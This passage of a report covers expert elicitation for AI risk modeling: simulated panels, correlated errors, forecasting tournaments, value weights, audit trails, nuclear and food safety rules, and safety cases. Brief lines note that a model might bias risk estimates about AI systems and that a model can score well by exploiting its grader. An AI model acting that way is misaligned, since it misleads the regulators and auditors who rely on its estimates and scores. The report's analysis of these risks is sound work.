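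*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists three uses for the estimates: choosing which defences to strengthen, choosing what to evaluate next, and checking whether a risk exceeds a threshold. A tenfold gap between the human and simulated panels matters most for the threshold check. Suppose a regulator won't allow a release that adds more than $1 billion in expected yearly damage. If the human panel's estimate is $3 billion and the simulated panel's is $300 million, the developer can release the system only if the regulator uses the simulated panel. The two panels might still agree on which step of the attack AI helps most, which would be enough to choose a defence.

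*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar point about competing risk models, and adds that thresholds may require conservative, upper-bound estimates. A simulated panel that tends to give low estimates is poorly suited to producing these. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage.

Some of those numbers are also partly artefacts of how the simulated experts set their ranges. In two scenarios, their estimates implied that current AI reduces the risk. They reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the averages.

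Murray and colleagues had a human expert review all the simulated estimates for implausible values. A little evidence suggests that such reviews work. In a test of the baseline numbers, analysts falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test had only one reviewer, and estimates that are all moderately low are probably harder to notice than a single false one.

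*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that simulated experts are valid at all. Others wanted to see them tested because suitable human experts are scarce. The report also warns of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed. A more capable model might recognise that it is helping to assess AI systems and give biased answers. Using another developer's model would only partly help, because it could have the same bias. Nobody can check the estimates against outcomes, since the catastrophes haven't happened, but the same is true of human estimates.

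### Errors that the copies share

Shared errors don't cancel in a simulated panel either, and copies of one model may share many of them. If each panellist's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k panellists has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If the correlation between panellists is 0.2, five of them are equivalent to about 2.8 independent panellists. If it is 0.8, five are equivalent to 1.2, and a thousand to only 1.25.

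Nobody knows how correlated simulated experts are on questions without answers, but personas seem to add little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, *Scalable Delphi* found that different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. The panellists' final agreement therefore mostly reflects the procedure, and an analyst can learn more from the first round and from comparing models.

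Different models can make the same mistake too. The ransomware briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The analysts meant the question to be about the amount paid, and the human experts read it that way. But four of the five panellists run on GPT-5.1, and four of the five run on Claude Opus 4.1, multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The wording allowed this reading, so the mistake was partly the analysts' fault.

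Revision then made the Claude panel's estimates worse. After reading in the summary that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, the only panellist that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, since the Claude panellists' written rationales didn't mention the multiplication. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every panellist's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Such a quick correction is an advantage over a human panel, but the researchers looked for the problem only because they had human answers for comparison.

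### Forecasting skill and questions that never resolve

AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, though it extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024.

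The tournament results are good evidence that AI systems can give useful probabilities, but they carry over only partly to risk parameters. The tournament questions resolve within months. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The outcomes then show which bots forecast well. Being able to select those bots matters a great deal, because Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. An analyst whose questions never resolve can't pick the best ten bots from outcomes.

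Some forecasting questions also come with a market price. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore score well just by staying close to the price, but it couldn't do this for quantities with no market price, such as the number of ransomware groups.

Calibration questions can fill part of the gap, as they do for human experts. The answers must be unpublished or newer than the model's training data, or the questions will test its memory. The clinic could easily write such questions about next winter's patients. For catastrophic risks, analysts have only proxies such as the benchmark results, and skill at estimating those may not extend to the quantities that matter.

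### Value weights from a model

Suppose the clinic asks a language model how many needless X-rays would be as bad as one missed case of pneumonia, and the output is 9. A value weight has to express what someone wants, but no physician, patient or manager has stated this one. A physician who says 9 can explain it to a patient, change it after hearing an objection, and take responsibility for the result. A model can also produce reasons for 9, but they aren't the reasons of anyone responsible for the clinic's decisions.

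More phrasings or a larger panel could show that the model's answer is stable, but the clinic would still need someone to adopt it.

The model can still help by predicting what the clinic's patients would say, as the physicians can, and the clinic can test its predictions with a survey. The model can also draft an answer for people to correct, as GPT-5.1 did with the rubrics in Lyu and colleagues' study. If the physicians compare the model's 9 with their own choices and accept it, it becomes their number. But they should state their own number first, because seeing the model's answer could shift theirs towards it.

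The same applies to risk thresholds. A simulated panel can estimate whether a release would add more than $1 billion in expected damage, but a regulator or another accountable body should decide how much damage is tolerable. Even measuring the harm in dollars, as Murray and colleagues do, involves a value judgement, because it leaves out any harm that nobody has priced.

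## What an auditor can check

After a clinic adopts a threshold or a regulator accepts a risk estimate, somebody outside the team may want to check it. Elicited parameters should make this easier because they come with an audit trail, the record that lets an outsider trace a parameter to its source and reasons. But "auditable" can mean several things, and elicitation helps with only some of them. An auditor might ask four questions:

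- Where did this parameter come from?
- Can somebody repeat the procedure?
- Is the value right?
- Does the running system obey it?

The answers depend on the kind of system:

| Question | Network with elicited numbers | Network with learned numbers | Language model trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | An expert's answer, with reasons if the analyst recorded them | A set of records and a fitting method | Each criterion has an author, but no single parameter has a source that explains it |
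| Can somebody repeat it? | The calculations, yes; the interviews, only roughly | Yes, with the same data and code | Only with the developer's data, code and computing power |
| Is it right? | Outcomes can show this for facts, but not for values | The same | Tests can show whether responses are good, but a single parameter has no right value |
| Does the system obey it? | The auditor can compare the software with the record | The same | The auditor can only test samples of its behaviour |

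The two networks differ only in the first two rows. The auditor can check whether either one runs as documented by comparing the tables in the software with those in the record and then entering a few patients. In the clinic's network, a patient with crackles should have a 25% risk of pneumonia and get an X-ray. If the physician also knows that the patient has heart failure, the risk should be 8%, with no X-ray. If the software orders one anyway, somebody has probably mistyped a number or the threshold. The auditor also has to test the larger system, because a correct 8% doesn't help if another component doesn't use it.

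### Readable and traceable

In the clinic's network, 62% of patients with pneumonia and no heart failure have crackles. That statement means the same thing whether a specialist supplied the number or an analyst calculated it from patient records. The network's form makes it readable, so a learned probability table is as readable as an elicited one. Van Vugt's seven learned parameters are also readable.

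Elicitation adds a record of who gave each number, by name or by a code such as "Expert 4", and their stated reasons. An auditor who asks about the 62% would find that the specialist gave pneumonia a strength of 0.6 and the leak a value of 0.05, and that the noisy-OR formula turned these into 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.62. The auditor can then ask why she said 0.6. If she was thinking of hospital patients, whose pneumonia is usually more severe, the number may be too high for the clinic, and the auditor can challenge it. If the 62% had been learned from data, the auditor would find a list of patients, which may well be better evidence but doesn't include anyone's reason for expecting the same percentage next year.

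An auditor may be unable to trace a parameter back to a particular expert's answer. In the pneumonia model based on 36 invented cases, the researchers fitted the coefficients to the clinicians' answers, so no clinician had stated any of the coefficients or could have defended them. For an auditor, these are learned parameters, even though all the data came from experts.

Experts may also make up their reasons after giving their numbers. An auditor can't tell this just by reading the reasons, but testing what they imply helps. If the specialist says her 0.6 is high because many of the clinic's patients smoke, she should give a lower number for non-smokers.

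An expert can give a sincere reason for an estimate that is still wrong. The practitioners in Morgan's study who greatly overestimated a coughing smoker's risk of pneumonia could have pointed to her fever and weak breath sounds, which were good reasons to worry.

### Cooke's four principles

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, review 45 expert panels and list four principles that a method must satisfy to count as scientific:

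- **Scrutability:** reviewers can see all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and all the processing tools, and competent reviewers can reproduce the results.
- **Empirical control:** the analyst tests the experts' numbers against observations.
- **Neutrality:** the method encourages experts to say what they really think and doesn't bias the result.
- **Fairness:** nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

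Everyone involved agrees on the method before seeing its result. Cooke calls this rational consensus. An auditor can check whether somebody chose the weighting to get a convenient answer by confirming that the protocol is dated before the results. The experts don't have to adopt the result as their own belief, but anyone who rejects it afterwards has to show that the method broke a further condition for scientific methods. A company can still walk away because it dislikes the number, but Cooke and Goossens don't count that as rational dissent.

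An auditor can use scrutability to check where a parameter came from and whether somebody can repeat the calculation, and empirical control to check whether the value is right. None of Cooke's four principles covers whether the running system behaves as the parameter specifies, probably because his panels supply numbers to human decision-makers. A builder of AI systems has to add that check, and also needs another way to justify value weights, since empirical control doesn't work for those weights.

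### The records that nuclear and food safety require

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study showed how widely experts differed. In the 1980s, two large studies used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. The studies' average results differed significantly, as did the estimates of the experts within each study. In the mid-1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored a committee to write rules for such studies. The procedure is still known by the committee's initials, SSHAC.

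Under the NRC's current rules, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the team has to record all the data, models and methods it considered and justify its technical interpretations. If it leaves out a model that other researchers have proposed, it has to explain why. The record must be detailed enough for an outside reviewer to reproduce the analysis. An independent panel follows the study from the beginning, and the review isn't complete until the panel sends the sponsor a closing letter.

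According to the guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range of interpretations, so confidence has to come from following the process and from the panel's endorsement. This is a much weaker check than Cooke's empirical control. The panel judges whether the team considered every defensible view, while calibration questions show how often the experts' ranges contain the truth. Cooke and Goossens describe the aim of the original 1997 rules as a census of expert opinion. Those rules allowed the analyst to give an outlier on a panel of five a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, so that the result would represent the wider community. An auditor should therefore not treat a closing letter as evidence that the hazard estimate is accurate.

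The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) applies similar rules to other subjects. The final report has to include:

- the data the experts received, including data they didn't use
- the key assumptions and any important calculations
- the judgements and the reasoning behind them
- how the team combined the judgements, how it treated outliers and what difference they made
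- how the results will be used, with any views the panel has on how long they will stay valid

The team also has to keep each expert's answers and record the reasons for any revisions. An auditor can then recombine the answers with different weights and see whether the decision changes.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (EFSA, 2014) describes a process that runs from defining the problem to documenting the result, and identifies who manages each phase. It accepts three procedures: the Sheffield method on which SHELF is based, Cooke's method and Delphi. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) adds that the process should concentrate on the most important parameters, with critical review at key decision points. Reviewers can then catch a badly worded question before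 the experts answer it.

### What the records brought to light

Cooke and Goossens describe a project on how radiation moves through soil, plants and animals. The analysts wanted experts to say how uncertain the models' transfer coefficients were, but the institutes that had built and maintained the models couldn't supply anyone able to do this. The analysts had to ask about quantities that experts could judge and work backwards to the coefficients. So an auditor can have little to go on even when people have written a model by hand and named every parameter.

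Another record showed that the calibration questions were badly chosen. In a study of space debris, the analysts tested experts on how many tracked particles entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly numbers and assumed they were growing, but the numbers turned out to look quite random. Cooke and Goossens call the choice of questions unsuccessful. An auditor who saw only the experts' final scores might have concluded that they knew little about debris in general.

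The NRC's 2024 guidance draws on three pilot projects and reports their problems. In a project on leaking valves, the experts understood "common cause failure", in which several parts fail for the same reason, differently. The sponsors, who were there as observers, joined the discussion to clarify the term, and the experts felt pressured by them. In another case, the analysts fitted a standard curve with a single peak to the experts' answers, which may have hidden a few instances where the answers reflected two competing views of how the equipment behaves.

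Most of these are faults in the questions, the meeting or the calculations, and a good record helps an auditor find them. It helps much less with a mistake that all the experts share, because they will probably give similar reasons for it.

### Whether to name the experts

The NRC wants reports to give the experts' names and backgrounds, because experts should stand behind their judgements and users want to know where information comes from. JNCC, a British nature conservation body, also attributes judgements to named people, but allows anonymity where it is required, as long as the record gives the reason.

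Studies that use Cooke's method usually list the experts in the report but don't publish who gave which answer, and the analyst keeps that information for the client's reviewers. If a client asks which expert gave "crazy assessments", Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that the client has paid for the data and can have the name, but should first consider whether knowing it would help.

Anonymity can make experts more candid. A valve manufacturer's engineer may not want to say publicly that the valves fail often. But without names, an auditor can't check for conflicts of interest, confirm that the experts are qualified or ask them what they meant. The organisers can solve most of these problems by publishing the answers under codes and giving the matching names only to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. This protects experts less well in a small field, where colleagues may recognise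 them from their reasoning alone.

The expert's role matters more for value weights than for probabilities. An auditor can test a probability against outcomes without knowing who stated it. But whether the clinic should use the figure of 9 needless X-rays per missed case depends on who chose that number and who authorised them to choose it. The public record should at least show whether it came from patients, physicians or the manager who pays for the X-rays.

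### Can people check explicit rules?

Many engineers assume that people can check a system's behaviour if its rules are written explicitly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this assumption with a robot version of capture the flag. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions such as "always" and "at some point in the next 20 steps".

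The 62 participants each saw 30 specifications, with the starting positions for each game, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. For example, a specification that says only to avoid the red team at all times and reach the flag within 20 steps is invalid, because a plan could satisfy it without ever bringing the flag home. A specification is also invalid if no plan can satisfy it.

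Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the test were valid, so approving all of them without reading would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Approving an invalid specification is the worst kind of error in an audit, because an audit's main purpose is to find the rules that allow a failure.

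Experience helped only a little. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such specifications were interpretable, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

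Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve the results with active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy was 65%, up from 45%, but it didn't differ significantly between participants who had active learning, those who also received feedback, and those who had neither. So the teaching probably doesn't explain the rise, which may come from differences in the participants or the tasks.

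These results don't carry over directly to a probability table. A physician can judge one entry, such as the share of pneumonia patients who have crackles, without working out every plan it permits. Most of Siu's participants also had no training in formal logic, and none had a career at stake. But the clinic's network presents a similar difficulty, because the combined effect of its entries is hard to see even when each entry is easy to read. Few people would guess from the tables how much learning that a patient has heart failure lowers the probability of pneumonia.

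Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a specification allows, or asking them which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a single one is. The experiment tested neither idea, but the first is easy to apply in the clinic. The analyst could show physicians the patients whom the component would send home and ask whether they agree. The analyst should deliberately include some patients whom it looks wrong to send home, since people who expect a system to work may approve whatever they see.

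### Checking 34 of 8,000 claims

Each missing arrow in a Bayesian network's diagram is also a claim, for example that pneumonia and heart failure are unrelated in the clinic's patients. An expert can check the claims in a three-variable diagram in a minute. The residents' diagram of food security in rural South Africa had 15 variables, and Eyre and colleagues found that it implied over 8,000 such claims.

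Nobody could review all the claims, so Eyre and colleagues kept only those about a single pair of variables and then selected the ones that seemed counter-intuitive. If several claims concerned the same pair, they used the one with the fewest conditions. They put the remaining 34 to a second panel of residents, which judged 11 to be false, accepted 21 and left 2 unanswered.

Eyre and colleagues conclude that the diagram is quite robust. A third of the answered claims were false, but the selection favoured doubtful claims, so the rate among the other 8,000 is probably lower. However, one missing arrow can make many claims false at once. If the people who accepted the 21 claims were as inclined to approve as Siu's participants, some of those claims are false too.

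The panel's reasons for rejecting 11 claims were more useful than the count. Members said that refugees from Mozambique were by now indistinguishable from South African citizens. They also said that age and education affect people's attitudes, which affect their willingness to farm, look for wild food or claim welfare. The diagram had no variable for attitudes. An auditor who knew only the count might have added arrows between existing variables, when a new variable could be the better fix.

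A panel can review a learned diagram in the same way, since it contains the same kind of claims. Eyre and colleagues had the residents check only the elicited diagram, but they compared predictions from all three networks with studies of real programmes. The elicited network and the one learned from data alone both predicted that raising employment would make a household less likely to have enough food, which conflicts with those studies. The network that combined both sources did not make this prediction. Eyre and colleagues consider the comparison very indirect evidence, since the programmes took place in other countries and some measured food security differently. But an auditor can use this kind of check without knowing where any arrow came from.

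### What an auditor can check in a learned system

An auditor can trace a learned parameter to the data it came from, and knowing about that data can prompt objections as specific as any that an expert's stated reasons might. For example, an auditor who reads that Groeneveld's pneumonia model was based on patients whose doctors already suspected the disease can predict that it will overestimate the risk in ordinary outpatients.

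Learned networks are also easier to reproduce than elicited ones. Rerunning the same code on the same data should give the same table, but a specialist may answer differently in a second interview. If the analyst interviews a new panel, the results can differ a great deal, as the earthquake studies of the 1980s did. That difference is still useful to an auditor, because it shows how much the parameter depends on who answered.

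Held-out tests, which use new cases, work for any system that makes predictions or writes responses. They are usually the main evidence for a language model, and their limits are easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of a medical model's responses and finds no invented facts. If 1% of the model's responses contained one, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%, but a service that answers 50,000 questions a year could still give nearly 500 responses with invented facts. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones and that the checker notices every invented fact.

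A rubric gives an auditor a readable list of what physicians wanted, with an author for each criterion. It doesn't show that the model learned those goals, since a model can also get high scores by exploiting the grader.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks can't be interpreted in terms of cause and effect, so an argument that a model is safe can't rest entirely on understanding its parts. An auditor could use partial findings to decide which responses to investigate, but not to establish why any one of the model's billions of parameters has its value.

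For questions of fact, a learned system that does well on held-out tests can be easier to trust than an elicited system that is thoroughly documented but has not been tested against outcomes. On questions of value, tests can only show whether the system follows a choice somebody has made. The auditor also needs a record of who made that choice, and training data rarely include one.

### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

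The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market. They must explain the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. They must also describe the training data and its sources, the tests, and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. The documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, so patients and the public may never see it.

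These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The clinic's threshold would be easy to document. The provider could write that the component orders an X-ray when the risk is above 10% because the clinic considers a missed case as bad as nine needless X-rays, then attach the elicitation record. But the Act doesn't require elicitation or a reason for each parameter. A provider with a learned model can meet the same duties by explaining why it chose the method, the data and the objective. In both cases, somebody could write the rationale after making the choice, so an auditor should ask for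 dated notes from the time of the decision, including the options the team rejected.

### Expert judgement in safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. They list expert judgement as one of seven families of evidence. Others include test results, formal proofs and data from real use.

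For the clinic, one claim might be that the component sends home few patients with pneumonia. The specialist's probabilities are evidence for this, but X-rays of a sample of the patients sent home would be much stronger. An auditor could see this gap in a safety case that cites only the specialist. Another claim might be that the component balances missed cases and needless X-rays as the clinic wants, and the elicitation record is the right evidence for that.

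Lee and colleagues note that evaluators of AI systems often have no established right answers and use proxies such as expert consensus. This weakens the argument, because a system that agrees with experts is safe only to the extent that the experts are right. The case should state how much the experts disagreed and how well they did on calibration questions, so that a reader can judge how much to trust the consensus. It should also say what the experts agreed about, because physicians can agree that a response meets a rubric without agreeing that the model is safe to use with patients.

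Records also go out of date. Many AI applications use a language model that another company maintains and can change without notice. When the model changes, the system's behaviour changes but the physicians' criteria and reasons stay the same. Each test result therefore needs a date and a model version, and somebody has to repeat the tests after an update. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after each round of testing, and a registry where oversight bodies could compare versions.
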